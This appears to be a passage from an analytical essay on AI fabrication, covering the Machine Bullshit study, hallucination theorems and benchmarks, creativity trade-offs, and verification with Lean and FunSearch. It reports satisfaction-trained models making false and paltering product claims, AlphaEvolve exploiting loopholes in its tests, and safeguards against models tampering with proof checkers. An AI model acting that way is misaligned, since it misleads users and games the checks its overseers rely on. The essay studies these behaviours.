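An experiment that comes closer to ordinary use appeared in July 2025. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose to measure indifference to truth by comparing what a model claims with what it "believes". To estimate the belief, they ask the model directly whether a statement is true and record the probability, p, that it gives to answering yes. They then look at what the model told the user about the same statement, and write y = 1 if it claimed the statement was true and y = 0 if it did not. The Bullshit Index is

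BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y across many statements. For a claim that is either 1 or 0, the correlation is

r = (m₁ − m₀)/s × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the average belief for statements the model claimed were true, m₀ is the average belief for the others, s is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true.

Suppose an assistant in a shop has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 about four features of a television, with a standard deviation of about 0.354. If it tells the customer that the television has the first two features and lacks the others, its average belief is 0.85 for the features it claims (m₁) and 0.15 for those it denies (m₀), and the share it claims (q) is one half. The correlation is 0.7/0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99, which gives an index of 0.01. If it claims the first and third features instead and denies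 the others, m₁ is 0.55 and m₀ is 0.45, so the correlation drops to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86.

| Claims about the four features | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes, no, yes, no | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | undefined | undefined |

An assistant that always says the opposite of what it believes gets the same low score as an honest one. This fits Frankfurt's contrast between liars and bullshitters. The sign of the correlation between the assistant's beliefs and its statements distinguishes the lying assistant from the honest one.

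In the fourth row, the assistant claims every feature except the one it considers least likely. Its claims still depend on how likely it considers each feature, but its threshold for saying "yes" is very low. The index of 0.35 therefore reflects optimism, which is a different fault from indifference to truth.

An assistant that says yes to everything has no index, because its claims don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. If it occasionally says no at random, its index will be close to 1. This could be bullshit, if training has taught it to say whatever sells the television, or just a habit of starting replies with "yes". The index can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only how closely claims follow beliefs.

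### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues applied the index to two of Meta's Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, before and after a round of RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each of 3,600 scenarios set in a simulated online shop, a customer wanted a particular feature and was choosing among three products, but could see only their prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or had no information either way. Another language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer.

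The table shows how often each assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

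The middle row shows fabrication in the plainest sense. In the bottom row, the assistant had information that contradicted its claim. After training, the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), and the models made many more positive claims about features they had rated as unlikely. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training left the models' beliefs largely intact but made the models less committed to reporting those beliefs.

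They also describe the trained assistant as "largely indifferent" to the truth, which is a little too strong. A completely indifferent assistant would claim the feature equally often whether or not the product had it. For Llama-3-8b, the two rates were 75.7 percentage points apart before training and 29.9 points apart afterwards. By this measure, the connection with the facts weakened by about 60% but didn't disappear.

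The experiment provides some of the evidence that DeVilling's theory of structural indifference lacked. Customers had little chance of catching a false claim about a feature while talking to the assistant, and more than 80% of the trained assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating.

### True statements that mislead

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading talk: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. All four became more common after training, and paltering increased the most, by 57.8%.

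In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. Two vacuums have one, at $302 and $363. A third costs $268, but the assistant has no information about its filter. Before training, the assistant recommended the $302 vacuum. After training, it recommended the $268 one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its value and popularity, but never mentioned that the other two certainly had the filter.

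The researchers estimated how each of the four kinds of talk affected the value of the customer's eventual choice, holding the other three fixed. Before training, paltering in an answer lowered that value by 0.49 on their scale, and an unverified claim lowered it by 0.58. After training, paltering lowered it by 0.89, while the effect of unverified claims had hardly changed. Because paltering misleads with true statements, a reader who checked the trained assistant's answers sentence by sentence could miss the most harmful part.

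Paltering is less clearly bullshit. A human salesman who palters has to know which facts to leave out, and he wants the customer to reach a particular false conclusion. That makes him more like a liar, or like Carson's exam student, than like Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care what his audience concludes about the subject. In the experiment, training for satisfaction produced several kinds of misleading answers, and "indifference to truth" describes only some of them well.

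### How far the results apply

Both Llama models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The training was also narrower than that of most developers, who use factual tests and expert raters as well as measures of satisfaction, although those tests have incentive problems of their own. Judging by the published examples, the models already behaved like assistants before this training, so the experiment shows what one extra round of training for satisfaction can do, but not that RLHF always has this effect.

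The counts of misleading talk are less reliable than the table of false claims. When 1,200 people judged a sample of answers, they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The language model that did the counting matched the majority opinion in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. But the majority opinion is not a very firm standard when people disagree this much.

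Another problem is that the definition of weasel words includes qualifiers such as "might" and "could", which an honest assistant needs when it is unsure. An assistant that hedged its guesses, as Kalai and colleagues advise, might score worse on this measure.

Other parts of the study test newer and larger models. The researchers wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, many of which had something to sell, such as a used car whose engine misfires. Asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Telling it to serve both the user and a company increased unverified claims by 26.1%. These results show how models respond to conflicting instructions, but they are weaker evidence of indifference to truth, since a human employee in the same position might also put the company first.

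The study also reports a Bullshit Index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for the larger GPT-4o, which would mean that the models' claims were almost unrelated to their beliefs. These figures deserve little weight. The correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give indexes of 0.52 and 0.87, so a decimal point is probably misplaced somewhere. In addition, the researchers used only scenarios in which the assistant had been told about a real drawback of the product. If the models believed what they had been told, their beliefs would all have been close to 1, and a correlation means little when one variable hardly varies.

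There seems to be no independent replication on these models or newer ones. A useful replication would train two copies of the same model in the same shop, one with raters who see only the prices and one with raters who also see the list of features. If the second copy's claims still followed its beliefs after training, the first copy's indifference would come from what its raters couldn't check.

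## Can fabrication be reduced without losing invention?

Training can increase fabrication. When Liang and colleagues rewarded two Llama models for satisfying customers, the models made up far more product features. On the view that fabrication is a feature, reducing it should also make a model write duller stories and propose fewer new ideas. If developers can remove most fabrication and keep the inventiveness, fabrication looks much more like an ordinary defect.

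### What the inevitability theorem proves

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as a computable function, one that a computer program could calculate, that returns a text for every text it is given. They define a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates there if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

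Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put the models in a numbered list and do the same with the questions. Then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
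| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | no | yes |

The correct answers can be defined so that model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on down the list. If answers can be any text and not just "yes" or "no", the correct answer to question 100 can differ from the answers of the first 100 models. With the correct answers defined this way, model 50 is wrong about every question from the fiftieth onwards, and each model likewise makes infinitely many errors.

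The theorem is very general because it assumes almost nothing about how the models work. But it also allows the truth to be anything, and the proof uses a truth chosen to contradict the models. By the same argument a pocket calculator hallucinates, since there is a formal world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. Hallucination in this sense is different from what worries a lawyer about invented court cases.

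Xu and colleagues also give examples that don't depend on an artificial truth, such as listing every string of n letters that uses only *a* and *b*. For n = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings, too many for any existing model to list, but a model can reply that it can't finish the list. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and *Why language models hallucinate* similarly treats "I don't know" as a valid reply to a request to break an unbreakable code. Xu and colleagues add that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply when a model receives outside knowledge, such as search results, as many assistants now do.

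Even infinitely many errors may not matter in practice. Suppose we number the questions again, and users ask question n with probability 1/2ⁿ. A model that gets the first 20 right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users will run into one only about once in a million questions (1/2²⁰).

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They strengthen the negative result by showing that one set of correct answers can make every possible model err infinitely often. But they also prove that a suitable training method and enough good data can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault.

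The mathematics partly supports this defect view. But "enough good data" is a hard condition to meet, because no amount of other text will reveal a birthday that nobody wrote down. Suzuki and colleagues also consider only models that give one fixed output for each input, and they leave the effect on variety to future work. So their theorem shows that the error rate can be very low, but not that such a model could still be inventive.

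### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a problem in which variety does matter. They define a "language" as any infinite set of texts, such as all the grammatical sentences of English or all the true ones. An opponent secretly picks a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each one, an algorithm has to output a member it hasn't seen. The algorithm can check whether a text belongs to any given candidate, but nobody tells it which candidate the opponent picked, whether its outputs are correct, or which texts lie outside the language.

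They prove that one algorithm always reaches a point, after a finite number of examples, where everything it outputs is new and valid. But it may do this by drawing on an ever narrower part of the language.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, and, for every k, the set of whole numbers from −k upwards. The opponent has revealed the numbers from −3 to 10. An algorithm that continues with 11, 12 and 13 can never be wrong, because every candidate contains those numbers, but it leaves out other negative numbers that may belong to the language. To include them, it would have to decide whether −50 belongs, and the numbers revealed so far fit both possibilities.

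Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this conflict is widespread. In their main setting, the model sees more and more random samples from the true language and should eventually be able to produce every unseen valid text and no invalid one. They show this is impossible for most interesting collections of candidate languages. The result covers any program that writes one token at a time, including a language model connected to a tool such as a code interpreter.

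The proof is by contradiction. If a model could eventually write exactly the valid texts, it would provide a test of what belongs to the true language, because we can determine whether a program that writes token by token could ever write a particular text. Anyone could then use the test to identify the true language among the candidates. But Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for these collections, nobody can reliably identify the language from valid examples alone.

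Much of this may not apply to assistants. By the theorem's standard, a model fails if it has any chance of writing an invalid text, or if there is any valid text it has no chance of writing. Ordinary language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so they fail automatically. A novelist who wants many plots also doesn't need every possible one. Kalavasis and colleagues consider a looser standard that lets the model miss a finite number of valid texts, and find that it doesn't help if the model must also eventually stop changing. But none of these results gives an error rate, which is what users care about.

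The most important assumption is that the model is trained only on valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a model also trained on invalid texts, labelled as such, can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list of candidates. In the example with whole numbers, the algorithm could include every number until it received −51 labelled as invalid, and then leave out −51 and everything below it.

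Pretraining is close to learning from valid examples alone, since the training text doesn't come with a list of false sentences. Post-training adds invalid examples whenever a rater or a test marks an answer as wrong. The theory therefore suggests that the conflict between validity and breadth is most severe for base models and that developers can ease it in post-training.

### A system that never makes anything up

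*Why language models hallucinate* rebuts the claim that fabrication is inevitable by describing a simple system that avoids it. The system has a database of questions and answers, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never fabricates. It also predicts ordinary text very badly, so it isn't calibrated in the sense the validity theorem requires. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because predicting text well makes these models calibrated.

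This refutes the claim that every system must fabricate, but such a system can do almost nothing that people want from an assistant. It replies "I don't know" when asked to translate a letter, summarise a report, fix a program or tell a bedtime story. It can't suggest a hypothesis, or combine two of its stored facts unless someone has also stored the combination. It is roughly Karpathy's search engine with a calculator attached. Someone who thinks that fabrication and invention are inseparable could cite it as evidence, since removing all fabrication has also removed all invention.

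Many systems are possible between this one and a base model, however. In the version of the theory that includes prompts, Kalai and colleagues define a separate set of errors for each prompt. The biography of Margaret Ellery is a valid reply to a novelist who wants a character, but an error when someone asks about a name on a photograph. They write that post-training should stop confident falsehoods "except when appropriate, e.g., when asked to produce fiction". A model that met this standard could invent as much as its users asked it to and still have an error rate of zero. The definitions allow such a model, but only experiments can show whether training can produce anything close to it.

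### How much the rates differ

The best evidence on how far developers can reduce fabrication comes from comparing models on the same questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis that originally had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they were meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Models have no search engine or other tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

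Another model then marks each answer. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number that are right but not precise enough, i the number that are incorrect, and a the number of abstentions. The test's two main measures are

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. Its index is 50. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although it answers only 10% of all the questions incorrectly. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it should have abstained.

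Leading models differ widely on this measure. The current version of Artificial Analysis' index, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November 2026 the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Both are among the most capable models available, so general capability evidently doesn't determine how often a model guesses.

The rate can also fall sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If fluent writing always came with a fixed amount of guessing, differences this large would be hard to explain.

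A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is good, because a model can get one by abstaining. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the current list, at 8%. In a September 2026 version of the page, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero and an index of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have placed fourth in their original test of 36 models, since only three scored above zero on the index.

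A model that makes few errors can also have a high rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current list, 79%, and the highest index, 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, had a rate of only 26% in the original test, but it answered just 16% of the questions correctly, so it got about 22% wrong.

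The best index was 4.8 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 a year later, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy. So models' knowledge can grow while their errors fall. But the test includes no creative tasks, which is a large gap for the feature view. It can't show whether Gemini 4 Argon is less inventive than GPT-6.2 Astra, or whether its caution would be the cause if it were. Tang and colleagues found that the more imaginative models tended to hallucinate less, which gives some reason to doubt that caution makes a model less inventive.

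When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful elsewhere, such as in coding new features. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails.

### Questions that make no sense

AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have answers. Teresa Kubacka's question about the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon" had none, and ChatGPT answered it anyway. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests for this kind of fabrication. Its second version has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real technical terms, but each rests on a basic conceptual mistake.

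According to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, Gostev tested over 80 models from 16 providers. Three other models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply. They mark it green if it clearly rejects the nonsensical premise, amber if it partly rejects it, and red if it accepts it. The final score is the average of the three grades. The judges agree about 80% of the time, which leaves a fair number of borderline cases.

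The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense prompts at least half the time. Towards the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70% of the time, well ahead of GPT and Gemini models. This is further evidence that the tendency to accept nonsense isn't built into language models, since Claude models learned to resist it within a few months while still writing well.

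Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 of the published replies, argues that the benchmark mixes up spotting nonsense with refusing it in a clear, direct style. This is plausible, because a model might notice that a question makes no sense, guess what the user meant, and answer that instead. A judge could well score this as partial pushback, although some users would find it more helpful than a flat rejection.

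One of the statistics behind the critique is less convincing. Orbis reports that the more closely a model agrees with any of the top scorers, the higher its own score, with correlations above 0.95. But if agreement means getting the same grades, a high correlation is almost guaranteed, whether the benchmark measures detection, style or both. A top scorer gets green on nearly every question, so a model that agrees with it must also get green on nearly every question and score highly.

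A more basic limitation is that all 100 of the benchmark's questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get full marks. A science-fiction writer may want two pages confidently explaining the electromagnon, and a model trained to reject the term on sight would be worse at writing them. Adding versions of the same questions that ask for a character's dialogue would show whether models can tell when invention is wanted.

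### Creativity before and after

Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity directly, with and without three methods of reducing hallucination. In *chain of verification*, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the draft, answers them, and revises. *DoLa* chooses each token after subtracting an early layer's scores for the possible tokens from the final layer's scores, which favours tokens that become more probable between the two layers. The third method retrieves relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

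They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For programming problems, they measured variety as the share of techniques in a model's program that do not appear in about 30 human solutions. For short stories, they measured how rarely a story repeats the same run of two to four words. The table shows how much each method changed these measures.

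| Method | Programming problems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | up to +12.5% for the smallest Llama, +2% to +4% for two other models, −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for two Llama models, about +2% for Mistral |
| DoLa | mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | about −8% for the smallest Llama, −3% to −2% for the others |
| Retrieved documents | −5% to +3% | not tested |

None of the methods had much effect on whether programs worked and obeyed the rules, or on how coherent the stories were and how well they followed instructions.

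These changes are small, and the measures are rough, since a program can use an unusual technique and not work, and a story can avoid repeating phrases and still be dull. The retrieval result is also of limited use, because the problems were puzzles told as short stories while the documents were coding tutorials and manuals, so the models may have received nothing useful.

Banerjee and colleagues looked for the cause of the DoLa results. They trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether its program would be unusual, and found that the early layers predicted this best. DoLa subtracts the scores of an early layer, so it may remove some of what makes the output varied. When they instead amplified the five layers most closely linked to creativity and weakened the five least linked to it, variety increased and the quality of the programs and stories didn't fall.

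This suggests that the loss comes from how DoLa works, not from accuracy itself. Chain of verification also aims at accuracy, but it makes the model reconsider its first attempt, which may be why variety went up. Mikhail Parakhin's "super-boring" chatbot may also have resulted from one crude way of suppressing guesses. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that reducing hallucination makes models less creative.

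### Can one model do both?

Glazer and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that creative stories and false answers share components in two small models. Shifting a model's internal activity away from the creative direction made its trivia answers more accurate, but it also made the model worse at two standard tests of creative thinking, naming unusual uses for objects and listing words that are as unrelated as possible. The researchers call the trade-off "structural" and expect that reducing hallucinations by targeting these components will also reduce creativity.

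The researchers found a similarity of about 0.7 between the creative direction and the direction for wrong answers, but their control slightly weakens this evidence. They compared both directions with one for positive and negative film reviews, which should have been unrelated to either. In the Llama model the similarities were close to zero, at −0.07 and −0.13. In the Qwen model they were −0.46 and −0.39, so even supposedly unrelated directions can be quite strongly related in that model.

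More importantly, a trade-off within one fixed setting need not be a trade-off for the whole system. Permanently removing the creative components would make the model's stories worse, but a developer could instead weaken them when a user asks a trivia question and leave them alone when a user asks for a story. The developer could use the overlap that Glazer and colleagues found to choose which components to adjust. They similarly propose that future models route creative and factual requests differently or separate them in training, but they didn't test this.

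Models can already switch between plain and unconventional writing to some extent when instructed to. Glazer and colleagues changed only the instruction between their plain and unconventional stories, and this shifted the model's internal activity along the creative direction.

In other experiments, GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions but guessed when the researchers told it to, and Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a sport for Michael Batkin only when it was continuing a sentence. Both models could still fabricate, and the request determined whether they did.

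None of these experiments trained a model to abstain on factual questions and then had people judge its fiction against that of an otherwise identical model. That comparison would test the feature view much more directly than any of the existing ones. If people judged the two sets of stories equally good, the claim that reducing fabrication also reduces invention would have little support.

Even a reliable switch would not be enough for requests that call for both modes at once. Glazer and colleagues mention the Harry Potter books, whose appeal depends on mixing facts with fantasy. A model writing in that style has to invent a magical platform and place it in a real London station, perhaps in the same sentence. A historian who asks for an imagined conversation between two real people needs the same mixture, but also needs readers to be able to tell which details are invented. The model has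 to decide, for each detail, whether it may invent it or must get it right.

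## What automatic checks on outputs can do

A model doesn't have to get every detail right if something else catches its mistakes before anyone relies on them. A *verifier* is any procedure, such as a test suite or a proof checker, that accepts or rejects an output regardless of how plausible it sounds. Much of mathematics and programming has verifiers that are strict and easy to run, so the case for fabrication as a feature is strongest there. A biography or a medical answer has no such verifier, so assistants must rely on weaker checks.

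### Proposing and testing

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes short programs and an evaluator "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas".

One of their problems concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of lists, each made up of n numbers that are 0, 1 or 2. No three lists in the collection can add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. When n is 2, the largest cap set has four lists, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. When n is 8, there are 6,561 possible lists, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

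FunSearch repeats these steps:

1. It picks two earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
2. The language model writes a new program that continues the series.
3. The evaluator runs the new program, which gives every list a priority. A fixed routine then adds lists in order of priority and skips any that would break the rule. The score is the size of the resulting cap set.
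4. The evaluator discards programs that crash, take too long or produce invalid output. The others go into the database with their scores.

The researchers drew about a million programs from the model. For n = 8, only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 lists, but that was larger than any previously known. The other 136 runs did no harm beyond using computing time. Nobody has to trust the model about the 512 lists, because an ordinary computer can quickly check all of the about 22 million ways to choose three of them.

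Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that rewrites whole files of code and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Novikov and colleagues restrict it to problems a program can grade, which excludes anything that needs a laboratory.

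Much depends on how outputs are graded. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a later study of 67 problems, reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the test instead of solving the problem. Some tests, for instance, checked that a function was positive only at selected points. The function cos(20πx) would pass such a test at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, because it equals 1 at each of those points, although it drops to −1 halfway between them.

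The same study offers some support for the feature view. Runs that used only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheaper one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper model's ideas were generally poorer but more varied, which helps when the evaluator throws away the bad ones.

### What a thousand proposals are worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them right, and a check passes all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 49 wrong proposals pass along with the 20 right ones, so only 29% of those that pass are right. If the check instead passes only 0.1% of the wrong ones, about one wrong proposal passes, and about 95% of those that pass are right, even though the model is no more reliable.

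In general, if a share r of the proposals is right and the check passes a share f of the wrong ones, the share of survivors that are right is

r / (r + (1 − r)f)

Now compare a wilder model that writes 10,000 proposals, of which 40 are right.

| | 1,000 proposals, 20 right | 10,000 proposals, 40 right |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes 5% of wrong proposals | 69 survive, 29% right | 538 survive, 7% right |
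| Check passes 0.1% of wrong proposals | 21 survive, 95% right | 50 survive, 80% right |

The weak check lets through 498 of the wilder model's bad ideas along with its good ones, but the strict check lets through only about ten. Many researchers would accept that many bad ideas to get twice as many good ones. So Andrej Karpathy's description of hallucination as the models' "greatest feature" comes closest to being true when the models work with a strict verifier.

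### Proofs that a computer checks

Proof checkers are about as strict as verifiers get. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects them.

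In 2023 the FunSearch team thought theorem proving was a poor fit for their method, because it was unclear how to score a proof that doesn't yet work. Newer models use feedback on individual steps from the proof assistant Lean. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that takes a statement whose proof is missing. A language model tries out steps and revises them based on Lean's feedback. An independent checker then confirms that the model hasn't altered the statement and runs the finished proof through Lean's kernel.

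EUREKA used an openly available DeepSeek model with no special training to prove 670 of 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set drawn from a difficult American university competition. The average cost was $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. Across all eight sets of problems in the study, about 42% of the cost went on runs that produced no proof. In the simpler runs, generating text took 86% of the running time and Lean's checks took 9%. Wrong proposals therefore take computing time to generate and check, but nobody has to read them.

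Open problems are more expensive. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models 492 unproved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers to prove or disprove. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, at an average cost of about $10 each. If all 345 failures used up their $50, the total cost was about $127 per settled conjecture. That is still cheap for new mathematics, though most of these conjectures had probably received little attention.

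A model with access to a computer might try to tamper with the checker instead of finding a proof. Adamczewski therefore had the model work in one isolated environment, compiled its proof in a second and checked it in a third. Even so, the checker used for the main result accepted 147 solutions, while another accepted 144. The other checker rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect, but accepted two solutions that the main checker had rejected only because it ran out of resources.

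Those defects point to the weak spot in this kind of checking, which is that Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. The kernel will reject any proof of it, which limits the damage. A statement that is true but weaker than advertised is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept its proof. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the theorems it published in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but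 the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

### Seventeen million lines

The most famous example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, except the obvious ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part one half. In an earlier attempt, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a different result, which Anthropic then had checked in Lean.

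On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had produced it with Claude, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as the product of months of expert-guided work. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

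No referee could have checked that by hand. Over the next day, people who use and develop Lean checked it by computer instead. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks, which follow questions that Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

- *Is the formal statement right?* It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
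- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
- *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it. They worked from the exported file, which is plain data, so no malicious code in the original could interfere.

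The communities certified the proof as correct. Claude may have tried thousands of false steps during those months, but the kernel would have rejected any that remained in the proof. People only had to judge whether a short statement in Mathlib matches what Riemann meant.

The proof shows that the hypothesis is true but doesn't yet give mathematicians a readable explanation of why. Still, the check clearly settles whether the model made something up, which is an open question for almost everything else an assistant writes.

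### Giving the model its sources

There is no kernel for history or medicine. The most common substitute is *retrieval*, in which a program searches documents and gives the model passages relevant to the user's question. If a passage contains the answer, the model is much more likely to repeat it than to invent one. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) recommends retrieval from a set of approved sources, partly because a system can then more easily decline to answer when those sources contain no evidence. The article's stated aim is to reduce the risk from hallucinations, not to eliminate them.

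Retrieval can fail even when the documents are good, because a passage influences the model's wording but doesn't dictate it. Suppose the man who takes warfarin asks again about ibuprofen, and the assistant retrieves a real guideline. One paragraph says that patients on warfarin may take paracetamol for short periods, and the next warns against ibuprofen. The model could mix up the two drugs, tell him that he may take ibuprofen for short periods, and cite the guideline correctly. This mistake is harder to spot than an invented guideline, because checking that the source exists won't reveal it.

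The search can also return the wrong document. A query about the Margaret Ellery named on the back of a photograph might find a different Margaret Ellery, and the model might describe the two as one person.

Retrieval also can't supply what nobody has written down. Adamczewski gave models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers while they worked on a sample of the open conjectures, and they settled no more of them than they had without it. This is weak evidence about ordinary factual questions, whose answers are usually in print, but it suggests that retrieval and invention suit different problems.

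### Asking more than once

Another kind of check needs no documents. It relies on the fact that guesses tend to change from one attempt to the next. The two-answer safeguard that Adam Kalai and colleagues tested in *Nature* relies on the same tendency.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a finer version of the same idea. Their program asks a question ten times and groups together the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go in one group if each implies the other, which a second model judges. The program then calculates the entropy, a measure of spread:

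H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. H is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.3, if they all differ.

The grouping matters because a model can say the same thing in many ways. In each row of this made-up example, the model uses one wording four times and two others three times each.

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy of wordings | Entropy of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
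| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "The capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| When is Kalai's birthday? | "15 June" (4), "3 July" (3), "1 January" (3) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
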